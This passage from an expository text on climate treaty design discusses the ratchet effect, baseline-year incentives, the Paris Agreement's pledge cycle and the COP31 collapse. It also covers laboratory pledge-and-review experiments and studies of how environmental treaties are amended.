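Sometimes a rule ties later duties to early effort, without any bargaining. Economists studying planned economies noticed that factory managers who beat a target received a higher one the next year, so managers learned not to beat their targets by much. Holding back now because good performance will raise later demands is called the ratchet effect.

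Under a Japanese efficiency rule, televisions sold in a future target year had to be at least as efficient as the best model sold in an earlier base year. Gallier and Sturm report that Amano and Ohashi (2018) found from sales data that manufacturers held back the efficiency of their televisions so that they could keep selling less efficient ones.

Gallier and Sturm tested for the same behaviour in a laboratory game. In every round, each group member divided money between a private account and a shared fund that benefited everyone. In one set of groups, members could contribute any amount. In a second set, each member had to contribute at least as much as in the previous round, and in a third set, each had to contribute more than in the previous round.

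Participants under both rules contributed substantially less at the beginning than those who were free to choose. Their contributions rose over time, but not enough to make up for the low start, so they gave less in total. In theory the rules should not have changed total contributions. A selfish player has a best total to contribute over the whole game, whatever the others do, and under the strictest rule would give less at first and more later. Gallier and Sturm suggest that participants started low because they were afraid of committing to high contributions while others free-rode. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, later reached a similar conclusion about rising minimums.

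Some experiments with pledges that can't be lowered found the opposite. Gallier and Sturm describe studies by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001) in which participants could keep revising their pledges during a round, and only the final pledge counted. Groups whose members could only raise their pledges contributed more than groups whose members could also lower them. Each round started afresh, so a generous pledge reassured the others without raising the minimum for the next round.

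### When the threat of a poor agreement helps

In most of these models, the hold-up problem is a drawback. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) found in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* that it can also give countries a reason to join. In their model, as in the ones above, a treaty limits emissions but not investment, and its members choose how long it lasts.

If every expected member joins, the members sign a long agreement, which encourages them to invest. If one country stays out, the others may prefer a short agreement, because they hope it will join the next time and don't want to commit to a smaller group for long. But everyone invests less under a short agreement, so emissions are higher later, which also hurts the country that stayed out. Free-riding doesn't have this drawback in the earlier models, where stable treaties had only three members.

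The size of the treaty this threat can support depends on how much countries rely on new technology. Harstad's survey measures this reliance with χ, the ratio of how steeply the cost of clean technology rises as a country builds more to how steeply its losses rise as it uses less energy. When χ is low, countries rely mainly on clean technology rather than on using less energy, so a period of low investment hurts them more. With a discount factor of 0.9, his formulas give a largest stable treaty of 39 members when χ is 0.95, nine when χ is 1.2, and four when χ is 2.

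The threat also has to be credible. If only one country is missing from a very large group, the others may decide that bringing it in isn't worth giving up years of investment, and sign the long agreement anyway. Harstad notes that when Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) changed the timing so that short agreements caused no hold-up problem, the treaty shrank again. Membership can also stay small if countries invest before deciding whether to join, or if they can build cheap clean technology quickly enough to avoid the hold-up problem.

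### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about whether early effort will count against the country that makes it.

| Setting | Can anyone gain by leaving the work to others? | Does early effort add to one's own later duty? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing experiment | No | No | More cooperation |
| Permanent cuts in small steps | Yes | No | More cooperation |
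| Harstad, short agreements | Yes | Yes, through bargaining | Less investment |
| Beccherle and Tirole | Yes | Yes, through bargaining | More pollution |
| Gallier and Sturm | Yes | Yes, by rule | Lower contributions |
| Battaglini and Harstad | Yes | Yes, mainly under short agreements | More members |

The required contribution rose in both the Beijing experiment and Gallier and Sturm's game, but in Beijing it rose by the same amount for everyone, whatever they had done before. In Gallier and Sturm's game, generous players raised only their own minimums, while selfish players could go on giving little. An agreement that tightens for all members on a fixed schedule is therefore much less likely to discourage early action than one that bases each member's next obligation on its past effort.

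The models also differ in what the parties know about each other. In Watson's model, small steps are useful because neither side knows whether the other is honest. In Harstad's, countries know each other's preferences and always keep to the agreed limits, so they have nothing to learn from a cautious start. A short first agreement only brings the next round of bargaining closer. Governments negotiating a real treaty usually face both distrust and further bargaining, so a short trial period that builds trust can also discourage investment.

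### Choosing the baseline year

Most emission targets are percentages of what a country emitted in a particular year or period, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can create a ratchet effect by itself.

A country might emit 100 units, be able to cut 10 of them easily now, and expect its next target to be 80% of whatever it emits when the target is set. If it waits, it will be allowed 80 units, but if it cuts now, it will be allowed only 72 (80% of 90). If each of the 8 lost units costs 5 to replace with further cuts, the penalty for cutting early is 40 a year, or 200 over a five-year target. There is no penalty if the target is based on emissions in a year that has already passed.

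By the same arithmetic, a country gains by polluting more in the baseline year. Raising emissions by 10 units that year would give it 8 extra units of allowance in every year of the target. A mild target makes this worse, because a country allowed to keep 95% of its baseline gains 9.5 units from the same increase, while one allowed to keep 50% gains only 5. Each unit is usually worth more under a strict target, however. Mild first targets therefore need a baseline year that has already passed at least as much as strict ones do.

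The 1987 ozone treaty based industrial countries' limits on their consumption in 1986, which had ended before governments signed. Companies therefore couldn't raise the limit by making more CFCs, and they didn't lose allowance if they cut early. A government could still misreport its 1986 figures, so a past baseline also needs reliable data.

The treaty set developing countries' baselines from their consumption in future years. For CFCs, it used their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower, and this cap limited what a country could gain by using more. For HCFCs, governments agreed in September 2007 to use the average of 2009 and 2010, which gave countries more than a year's warning. Under the schedule they adopted, a country that used an extra 10 units in each of those two years would be allowed about 116 more units in total before 2040. For HFCs,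 the 2016 Kigali amendment used 2020 to 2022 for most developing countries, and 2024 to 2026 for India and some others.

It is hard to tell whether any government deliberately inflated these baselines. High consumption in 2009 and 2010 would not prove it, because experts were already predicting rapid growth in HCFC use before governments chose those years. Convincing evidence would have to show that during the baseline years consumption rose faster than its earlier trend, then slowed afterwards, and that this didn't happen in similar countries whose baselines were already fixed. The Japanese television study is better evidence that companies respond to this kind of incentive, but it doesn't show how governments behaved under the ozone treaty.

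Governments may have accepted the risk because many developing countries were still expanding their use of refrigeration in 2007, and a baseline from years earlier would have given them a much stricter limit. A baseline in the near future made the agreement easier to join, but it temporarily rewarded countries for using more.

### Rules that reward early action

Setting the baseline in a past year removes the simplest reason to delay. A published schedule of percentage cuts also solves much of the hold-up problem, because a country knows its future limits before it invests and keeps the full benefit of being well prepared. Easier limits for countries with poor technology bring the problem back, but may be necessary to persuade them to join. Basing special terms on something a government can't easily manipulate, such as income per person, is safer than basing them on what it says further cuts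 would cost.

The schedule should last long enough for investors to recover most of their costs. For equipment that lasts 20 years, a five-year schedule is too short unless investors expect the limits to continue. Governments still need to revise the schedule as they learn more, so the old limits should stay in force until they agree on new ones. Delegates can gain from being unprepared if they know the treaty will lapse when talks fail, but they gain much less if the existing limits will continue.

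In the models, steps that are hard to reverse also help, provided that everyone takes them. If the same schedule binds all members, each can make costly cuts with less fear that the others will reverse theirs. A rule that only prevents each country from weakening its own voluntary pledge offers no such protection. Gallier and Sturm's participants responded to a rule like that by promising little at the start.

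## The Paris Agreement's five-year pledge cycle

The Paris Agreement of 2015 relies on pledges that governments write for themselves. Each pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), usually sets a target for the country's emissions in a particular year. Governments renew their NDCs every five years, and negotiators expected each one to go further than the last.

In 2015, existing policies put the world on course for about 3.6°C of warming by 2100, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025). Ten years later the figure was about 2.6°C. But nearly all the improvement came in the first five years, and the round of pledges that closed in 2026 hardly changed the outlook.

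### How the ratchet mechanism works

The ratchet mechanism is the Paris cycle of pledge, collective review and new pledge. These are its main provisions:

- Article 4.2 requires each country to prepare NDCs and to pursue policies aimed at achieving them. It doesn't require the country to succeed.
- Article 4.3 states that each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Negotiators wrote "will" here and kept "shall" for firm duties. Each government decides for itself what counts as progression.
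- Article 4.9 requires a new NDC every five years.
- Article 13 requires countries to report on their emissions and on progress towards their NDCs, normally every two years. Experts review the reports, and other governments can then ask questions.
- Article 14 sets up the global stocktake, in which the parties assess their collective progress every five years. The first one ended in 2023. The second is due in 2028, two years before the next NDCs.
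- Article 15 creates a compliance committee, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case when a country fails to submit an NDC or a report, but it can't judge whether the NDC is ambitious enough.

The stocktake can show that the pledges are too weak in total, but no procedure divides the shortfall among countries. Even the duty to submit a pledge is hard to enforce. NDCs for the latest round were due in February 2025. By the end of August 2026, 154 parties had submitted one, according to National Herald's *Current climate pledges to cut emissions by just 6 pc by 2035* (2026). About 40 others had not, and they faced no penalty.

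Governments chose this design because of their experience with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Harstad's *International Climate Action* (2023) describes Kyoto as a top-down treaty with binding cuts, averaging 5%, for 37 countries. Kyoto set no targets for developing countries and the United States never ratified it, so negotiators in Paris sought to bring nearly every country in by letting each government write its own target.

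### Paris and the ozone treaty compared

| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets a country's limit? | The parties together | The country itself |
| Does the limit bind? | Yes | No, although submitting a pledge is a legal duty |
| What if no one acts? | Scheduled cuts go ahead | Old pledges run out and no common limit replaces them |
| How do the parties decide? | By consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if that fails | By consensus |
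| Penalties for outsiders | Bans on trade in the controlled chemicals | None |
| Substitutes | Few in 1987; the main CFC producers went on to sell them | Cheap for much of electricity and road transport; often sold by competitors of the fossil fuel industry |

When talks under the Paris Agreement fail, each government keeps whatever target it last chose and can miss it without breaking the treaty, whereas the ozone treaty's limits stay in force even if its talks fail.

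The Paris Agreement was adopted under the 1992 UN climate convention, whose members have never adopted a rule for voting on ordinary decisions. The convention requires consensus on the rules of procedure. When members first met in 1995, they could not agree on the voting clause in the draft rules, partly because some oil exporters opposed majority decisions. They have applied the rest of the draft ever since. Any one of nearly 200 countries can therefore block a decision, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* (2026) explains. A government that wants to keep its veto can also block the adoption of a voting rule.

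As an exception, the parties can adopt amendments to the treaty by a three-quarters vote, but an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. A voting rule for ordinary decisions wouldn't let a majority tighten anyone's target either, because the agreement lets each country decide what its own NDC contains. Voting would help mainly with common rules, such as how countries should describe their targets.

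### Three rounds of pledges

Governments have now completed three rounds of pledges, the first around the Paris conference, the second around the Glasgow conference of 2021, and the third between 2024 and 2026. In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026), the International Energy Agency calculated how fast energy-related carbon dioxide emissions would change each year if countries met their pledges.

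| | Average change per year |
|---|---|
| Actual trend since 2010 | +1.1% |
| First round, submitted in 2016 | +0.6% |
| Second round, around Glasgow | About −1% until 2030 |
| Third round, from 2024 to 2035 | +0.4% |
| Third round, including conditional pledges | −0.3% |

A country will carry out a conditional pledge only if it gets something in return, usually money or technology from abroad. Emissions that grew 0.4% a year would be about 4.5% higher after 11 years, while emissions that fell 0.3% a year would be about 3% lower.

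The second round of pledges went much further than the first, as the ratchet mechanism's designers had hoped. The third-round pledges imply slower emissions cuts than the second. Some of that slowdown arises because the IEA removed US pledges from the total after the United States withdrew. The second and third rounds also cover different periods, so the comparison is a better guide to the direction of change than to its exact size.

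A round can be weaker in this sense even if every country respects Article 4.3. Suppose a country emits 100 units in 2025, has pledged to emit 90 in 2030, and then pledges 85 for 2035. The new target is lower than the old one, so the government can call it a progression, but the planned cut has slowed from 2 units a year to 1. Negotiators could have ruled this out by requiring each pledge to at least maintain the previous pace.

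Article 4.3 may also encourage low pledges through the ratchet effect. Climate Action Tracker notes that India passed its target of 50% non-fossil power capacity years ahead of schedule. That could reflect caution, unexpectedly cheap solar panels or a deliberately easy target, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

Pledges differ widely between groups of countries. The IEA estimates that the new pledges of advanced economies imply emissions cuts of 5.5% a year, while those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6% a year, only slightly less than the 2.7% implied by their previous pledges. Many emerging and developing countries pledge cuts relative to a forecast of what they would otherwise emit, so they can meet their pledges even if their emissions rise. A higher forecast makes the target easier to meet. Nigeria has dropped this method and now pledges to cut emissions to 32.2%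 below their 2018 level by 2035.

Governments have also done little to strengthen the targets they already had. The treaty lets them do so at any time, but Mexico is the only member of the G20, a group of large economies, whose latest plan strengthened its 2030 target. UNEP expects six G20 members to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian (2026). India is one of the six, but its target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, and its total emissions are still rising.

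### Why estimates of the same pledges differ

In October 2026, two UN bodies published seemingly very different estimates of what the pledges would achieve. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* found that countries' pledges would reduce global emissions by 11% to 15% by 2035. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) put the reduction at 6%, or 9% if countries also carried out their conditional pledges.

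Most of the difference arises because UNEP measures cuts from 2025 and the UNFCCC measures them from 2019, and emissions rose between those years. UNEP puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each greenhouse gas by how strongly it warms the climate. Its percentages therefore imply emissions of between 49.6 and 52 billion tonnes in 2035. The UNFCCC's figures from a year earlier imply 2019 emissions of about 55.6 billion tonnes, including land use. Cuts of 6% and 9% from that level would leave 52.3 and 50.6 billion tonnes. The two estimates of global emissions in 2035 are therefore very close.

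Whether forests are counted can matter as much as the choice of year. According to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action needed* (2025), the UNFCCC projected in November 2025 that the pledges submitted by then would cut emissions by about 12% between 2019 and 2035 if land use is included, but only about 7% if it is not. Its totals imply that land would go from releasing roughly 2.5 billion tonnes in 2019 to absorbing half a billion in 2035. The loss of the American pledge is a more likely explanation for much of the change from the 12% figure in 2025 to the 6% figure in 2026 than governments halving their ambition.

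The warming estimates depend on which promises one assumes governments will keep. Common Dreams' *World Barreling Toward 'Irrecoverable Overshoot of 1.5°C,' Report Warns During COP31* (2026) gives Climate Action Tracker's November figures, which can be compared with those in the two UN reports.

| Assumption | Climate Action Tracker | UNEP | UNFCCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.7°C | 2.8°C | – |
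| Countries meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.6°C | – |
| They also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.3°C |
| They meet every target they have announced | 1.9°C | – | – |

The UNFCCC's range is lower than UNEP's 2.6°C, but it assumes that countries will also meet their promises to reach net zero emissions between 2040 and 2070. When UNEP makes a similar assumption, its estimate falls to 2.1°C, which is within the UNFCCC's range. The 2035 pledges alone lower warming by only 0.1°C or 0.2°C compared with current policies. Most of the apparent progress comes from promises due decades from now, when other governments will be in office.

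All of these estimates are far from the treaty's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. To keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as UNEP still considers possible, emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, at least three times the cut countries have pledged.

### The United States leaves

The United States began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had already left once, in November 2020, and rejoined three months later. A country needs to give only one year's notice to leave, and it loses no trade by leaving.

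Climate Action Tracker estimates that the American targets would have reduced warming by up to 0.1°C, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C back to its projections. These figures measure the effect of losing the pledged cuts. Actual emissions depend on what American governments do at home, and the early signs are poor. In 2025 the country's emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, the largest increase of any major economy, which Yeni Şafak's *World on track for 2.6C warming as climate action falls short* (2026) attributes to growing electricity demand and more coal power.

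The withdrawal also narrowed the gap UNEP reports between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve. If a country has pledged to emit 60 units but its policies will lead to 80, it adds 20 to the gap. Once it leaves, UNEP has no pledge to count and uses 80 for both figures, so the gap shrinks by 20 even though emissions stay the same. According to Mail & Guardian, this is the main reason the gap narrowed in UNEP's 2026 report.

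So far, no other large country has followed the United States out of the agreement. Every G20 member except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States has submitted a plan with a target for 2035. This is some evidence that the Paris design can survive the loss of a major member, although staying is easy when each country sets its own target.

### The failure in Antalya

The convention's members hold a yearly summit, the Conference of the Parties (COP). COP31 took place in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026 and ended without a cover decision, which is the summit's overall political statement. Dinakar (2026), in *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*, counts this as only the third such failure since 1995.

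The final draft, the "Antalya Pact", reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and proposed that electricity supply 35% of the energy the world's consumers use by 2035. It also supported a large expansion of carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it enters the air. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the pact did not explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels, although governments had agreed to do so in 2023.

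Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the European Union, blamed "some oil states" for hijacking the summit. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to endorse a text that did not name the main cause of climate change. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, insisted that money was not the reason for the failure. Russia had opposed wording on a move away from coal, oil and gas, warning that it could make energy less secure and more expensive. Saudi Arabia's negotiator said countries should be free to choose among all solutions.

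Many developing countries blame the EU, saying that they were willing to accept a flawed text but the EU brought it down with an ultimatum. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that the EU threatened to walk out and pressured a smaller country. Officials from the least developed countries and the African Union told Dinakar that the EU had arrived intending not to honour earlier promises of climate finance. India and China accepted the draft despite reservations.

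Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, a group that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and they rely on unnamed sources for what happened in private. But the two accounts agree on much of the sequence. Opponents of fossil fuel language kept it out of the draft, and its supporters then refused to accept the draft without it. Both sides relied on the need for consensus, which gives power to anyone who objects.

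A vote might not have settled the dispute. According to Chatterjee and Kung's sources, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported its position. The same sources said that more than 100 developing countries did not support it. There were fewer than 200 parties, so the two counts can't both be right. The EU's side was close to a two-thirds majority if the first is correct, but had less than half of the parties if the second is.

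The missing statement would not have bound anyone. The parties' failure to agree on guidance about what NDCs should contain is more serious for the pledge cycle. Because some countries use a past year as their baseline and others use a forecast, it is hard to tell whether similar countries are making similar efforts. The parties also failed to agree on how they make decisions. Under the draft rules of procedure, both subjects automatically go onto the next summit's agenda.

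Governments did adopt separate decisions on adaptation and on help for workers as economies move to cleaner energy. The head of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, called the outcome a failure of leadership rather than of the Paris Agreement, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. Leaders could have compromised, but the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, conceded that the consensus process needs to evolve, according to IBTimes UK's *COP31 Climate Deal Fails* (2026).

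### Pledges and contributions in the laboratory

Supporters of the ratchet mechanism expect review to improve behaviour, because governments don't want others to see them promise little or break their word. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this idea on 195 German students in groups of five.

Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and chose how many to contribute. Each group member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, whatever its colour. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20, which represented climate catastrophe. Each chip above 50 reduced the chance of that loss by two percentage points, until the chance reached zero at 100 chips.

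The black chips represented cheap cuts in emissions, and each group had only 25. To have any chance of avoiding the loss, its members had to give up expensive red chips too. Above the threshold, contributing a red chip cost its owner €1 and gave each of the five members €0.45, or €2.25 in total. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each student did better by keeping the chip.

The students first chose a group target, then announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three versions of the game, the students also graded one another's behaviour, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

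In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Review raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. The largest increase came in groups whose members graded one another at the end. These groups contributed 19% more than groups without review, which reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. With so few groups, even that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

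Eleven of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and six contributed 50 or fewer. The 11 successful groups had pledged an average total of 91 chips, compared with 75 for the six that failed. Groups with low pledges rarely did well, but some groups with high pledges also did badly, because a few members promised a lot and gave little. The others noticed this after the first stage and reduced their contributions.

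Review had a better chance of working in the game than in the real negotiations because there were only five players, everyone could see exactly what the others had given, and all pledges were in the same unit. But the students played for money only once, so they could not build a reputation over several rounds or raise their pledges after a stocktake. The experiment therefore tests review but not the five-year cycle. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that pledge and review does no harm but needs support from other agreements. They recommended agreements on particular gases and industries, including the ozone treaty's HFC amendment, which governments adopted four months later.

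### What changes if countries can reject pledges

Review is more powerful if countries can reject a set of pledges they think is too low. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2021) models a negotiation in which each country proposes its own emissions cut and all countries must then accept the whole set. If one rejects it, they start again after a delay that hurts them.

When countries know exactly what the others will accept, they pledge nothing beyond what they would do anyway. When they are unsure, each has a reason to pledge more, because a slightly larger cut makes a rejection less likely. In Harstad's simple example, each of n countries pledges

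w(n − 1)α/β,

where α is what a unit of another country's cut is worth, β measures how fast the cost of cutting rises, and w is the weight that a country gives to the others' interests. Under ordinary bargaining w is 1. Under pledge and review it is at most one half. With 20 countries and both α and β equal to 1, ordinary bargaining would lead to cuts of 19 units each, and pledge and review to 9.5 at best.

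Smaller cuts can bring in more members, as modest targets do in Finus's models. With the same payoffs, 37 countries under ordinary bargaining would cut a total of 1,332 units. To cut more than that, a pledge-and-review treaty would need 53 members at the highest possible value of w and 116 at a w of 0.1. Broad membership can therefore make up for small pledges, but the number of members needed depends heavily on how much countries fear a rejection.

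Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compared the Paris and Kyoto designs using Battaglini and Harstad's model of investment and membership. They found that the Paris design attracts many more countries. But in a large share of the economies they examined, the Kyoto design was better for some countries and worse for none, because each member of the larger Paris group cut emissions so little.

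In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) tested a two-player version of Harstad's model. Each player had 12 units and could pledge any amount of them to a shared fund that paid each player three-quarters of the total. If both gave everything, each ended with 18. If one gave everything and the other gave nothing, the giver ended with 9 and the other with 21. But pledges took effect only if both players approved them. In the simplest version, a rejection left each with 12, so a player who pledged nothing could not count on getting 21, even if the other pledged everything.

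Review improved results in every version of this experiment, even when the players knew what payoffs a rejection would bring. In the simplest version the improvement lasted for all 20 rounds, whereas cooperation in such games usually declines. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that players could offer a lot without risk, because they could withdraw if their partner offered little.

This probably explains much of the difference from Barrett and Dannenberg's results, since their students could only express disapproval. The Paris Agreement now resembles their game more closely. In 2015 governments could see most of one another's first pledges before deciding whether to join. Today, no country can reject another's NDC, and a country can make its own pledge depend on the others' being good enough only by writing that condition into the pledge.

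Trade measures or other benefits reserved for members could help. An earlier paper by Harstad (2018), also called *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, argues that their main value may be indirect. They could give countries more to lose by leaving, which would let members return to tougher, top-down bargaining without too many countries quitting.

### How much of the progress was due to Paris?

Defenders of the agreement think these models misrepresent the problem. Hale (2020) argues in *Catalytic Cooperation* that climate action often benefits the country that takes it, that some governments want to act before others, and that action becomes cheaper as more countries join. If so, a treaty can help willing countries go first and let falling costs bring in the rest, without having to punish free-riders at the start.

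In the earlier two-country example, a cut cost a country 3 and brought it a benefit of only 2. Suppose the cut also cleans the local air, which is worth 0.5, and early movers have lowered the cost to 2.4. The next country then gains 0.1 by cutting, whatever the other does. Hale does not claim that this will happen everywhere. In *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now*, he notes that the agreement has no tools to coerce laggards, and he expects industries that depend on fossil fuels to fight harder as the transition threatens their existence.

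In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Charles Sabel and David Victor are more sceptical of global diplomacy but share Hale's interest in learning by doing. They want governments and companies to solve problems one industry at a time, as the ozone treaty's technical panels did. They think the Paris Agreement is best used to encourage such experiments and spread what works.

Climate Analytics' *The Paris Agreement is working* (2025) makes the strongest claim for the treaty's effects. It says the treaty sent a long-term signal that helped move investment from fossil fuels to clean energy, which now attracts about twice as much money. The timing is consistent with this, but cheaper equipment would have moved investment in the same direction. Climate Analytics is a partner in Climate Action Tracker, so its figure of one degree less warming does not independently confirm the tracker's.

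Renewable power capacity has grown three times as fast since 2015 as that year's scenarios projected, and solar capacity seven times as fast, according to a UNEP finding reported by Mail & Guardian. Some of the fall in projected warming must therefore come from panels and turbines that forecasters did not expect. Solar prices had been falling for years before the Paris Agreement, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories.

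Policy and technology are hard to separate, though, because subsidies and mandates create the market in which costs fall. UNEP's review of more than 220 evaluations found that electricity policies cut the sector's emissions by an average of 9% compared with no such policy. This is good evidence that climate policies work, but governments might have adopted many of them without Paris.

The baseline forecasts may also have been too pessimistic. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, an essay critical of pledge and review, notes that China accounted for 89% of the growth in world coal use between 1990 and 2011. China's coal use then nearly stopped growing by 2014, which the essay attributes to concern about smog. Almost any later outcome would look like progress against forecasts based on the earlier boom. This is a serious objection to comparisons with older projections, such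 as the UNFCCC's estimate that emissions would have risen by 20% to 48% by 2035 without Paris. It is a weaker objection to comparisons with Climate Action Tracker's 3.6°C estimate, because that dates from 2015, when the slowdown was already visible.

The stall after 2020 is hard to explain by technology alone. Clean electricity kept expanding, and in 2025 it met all of the growth in the world's demand for power, according to LBC's *World faces 'irrecoverable overshoot' on warming without rapid action* (2026). If cheaper equipment were enough, projected warming should have kept falling. Climate Action Tracker explains that backward steps elsewhere, including new fossil fuel projects, cancelled out the gains.

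The stall is also hard for defenders of the pledge cycle to explain. By 2025 governments had completed a stocktake, and solar panels and batteries were far cheaper than in 2015. In Hale's account, as in the membership models, those are good conditions for stricter commitments. Ozone negotiators responded to similar news about costs by setting limits that bound every party. Under the Paris Agreement, a government can use the cheaper technology without promising more, and many did so in 2025.

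## Other treaties that started weak

Governments have repeatedly tightened the ozone treaty, while their climate pledges have barely improved since 2021. With only two treaties, almost any difference between them could explain the contrast. Hundreds of other environmental treaties and several arms control agreements provide more evidence on what happens after a weak start.

### Soft treaties and strict ones

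Downs compared two ways of starting a treaty in his 1998 article on enforcement. (He developed the argument with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, published in 2000.) He began with 50 environmental agreements from a UNEP register, all of them in force and signed by the United States. Fourteen had every feature that supporters of soft starts recommend:

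- nearly universal membership
- mild first duties, with few targets or deadlines
- decisions by near-unanimity
- negotiation instead of penalties when a member falls short

He calls these agreements transformational, because their supporters expect regular meetings and shared information to change what states want. Seven others, which he calls sequential, began with much stronger enforcement and added members in stages.

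Downs and his colleagues measured depth by comparing members' behaviour at signing with later published accounts of what the agreement had changed. By this measure, the median sequential agreement was 53% deeper than the median transformational one. Nearly a third of the transformational agreements, presumably four of the 14, appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained after they allowed for the number of members. The sequential agreements still gained members, growing by an average of 308%, which would take a treaty from ten members to about 41.

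This is evidence against soft starts, but the measure counts every change after signing as an effect of the agreement. If the founders of a strict agreement already planned to cut pollution, those cuts make the agreement look deep. Downs also calls the scale crude. With only seven sequential agreements, one or two unusual cases could move the median a lot. His list also leaves out agreements that never took effect and those the United States refused to sign.

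The result is a stronger warning about the Paris design, which has all four soft features, than about the 1987 ozone treaty. That treaty had modest limits, but it also had deadlines, a voting rule and trade restrictions, so it would not have qualified as transformational when governments signed it.

### Counting amendments

Later studies have used much larger samples to ask which treaties their members revise most often. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) analysed 371 environmental agreements to estimate how likely a treaty is to change at each point in its life. Members changed a treaty more often when it had well-developed institutions, when its text provided for later revision, when many new countries joined, and when few of the original signatories ratified it.

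The last finding suggests that revision is not always a sign of success. Laurens and colleagues argue that when signatories fail to ratify, the others may change the terms to win them over. One of their examples is the 1990 ozone amendment, which provided money for developing countries after India and China had refused to join. The ozone parties also tightened their limits at that meeting, but members of another treaty might attract reluctant states by loosening the rules.

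*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It distinguishes 28 types of provision that restrict trade from 20 that encourage it. Agreements with more restrictive provisions had more amendments and gained more members.

Lobbying by companies may explain both results. A trade restriction helps firms in member countries that sell cleaner products, and those firms then lobby for stricter rules. Exporters in non-member countries lose customers and press their governments to join. For example, members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships from non-member countries. The ships' owners lobbied their governments, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fishing practices and joined.

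The correlation could also arise because trade restrictions are only useful when a problem involves goods that cross borders. Such problems may be easier to regulate anyway, since it is easier to check a shipment of refrigerators at customs than to measure a country's total emissions.

Both studies count changes without measuring whether they made the duties stricter. The 1946 whaling convention has 70 amendments, but many were routine, because its members set catch limits in an annex that they revise regularly. The count of 19 for the ozone treaty must include adjustments, because the parties have adopted only five amendments in the strict sense. A treaty with no amendments hasn't necessarily failed. Governments have never amended the 1973 polar bear agreement, but it prohibited most hunting from the start.

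A treaty's membership also affects whether it adds commitments later. Böhmelt (2026) argues that poorer countries often have reasons to support new environmental commitments, but that this changes when they depend heavily on exports that damage the environment. He finds that where this dependence is high, agreements with more lower-income members are less likely to add commitments. A treaty that attracts such countries with mild initial duties may therefore gain members with a strong reason to resist stricter ones.

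Some agreements are difficult to change from the start. Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, found 491 amendment procedures across 691 environmental agreements, which suggests that at least 200 agreements had none. According to Boockmann, in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, treaties have become less flexible since the 1970s, possibly because their duties have become more demanding. A country that has to make investments it can't reverse will want protection against a change in the rules. He did not test this explanation statistically, but if it is right, governments will find it easiest to agree on a flexible procedure while the duties are still light.

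Governments may not have to make every part of a treaty weak to attract members. Bernauer argues that depth has several dimensions, so there is no single trade-off between depth and participation. A treaty can combine loose limits with strict reporting, as the 1987 ozone treaty did.

These studies show which features tend to accompany change, but we need to look at individual treaties to see why members made their rules stricter or failed to.

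### European air pollution

In the 1970s, Scandinavian governments complained that sulphur from British and continental power stations was acidifying their lakes. The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which more than 30 countries signed in 1979, required members only to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it as far as possible. It set no numerical targets, but it created a body that met every year, and it supported a shared network of monitoring stations whose data showed how much of each country's pollution came from its neighbours.

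The members then added a series of protocols:

- In 1985 they agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The United Kingdom, Poland and the United States stayed out.
- In 1988 they agreed to freeze emissions of nitrogen oxides, generally at 1987 levels. They also promised to start negotiating further cuts within six months of the protocol taking effect.
- In 1994 they gave each country its own sulphur limit, based partly on how much acid the affected soils and lakes could absorb. The United Kingdom joined this time and accepted a cut of 80% by 2010.
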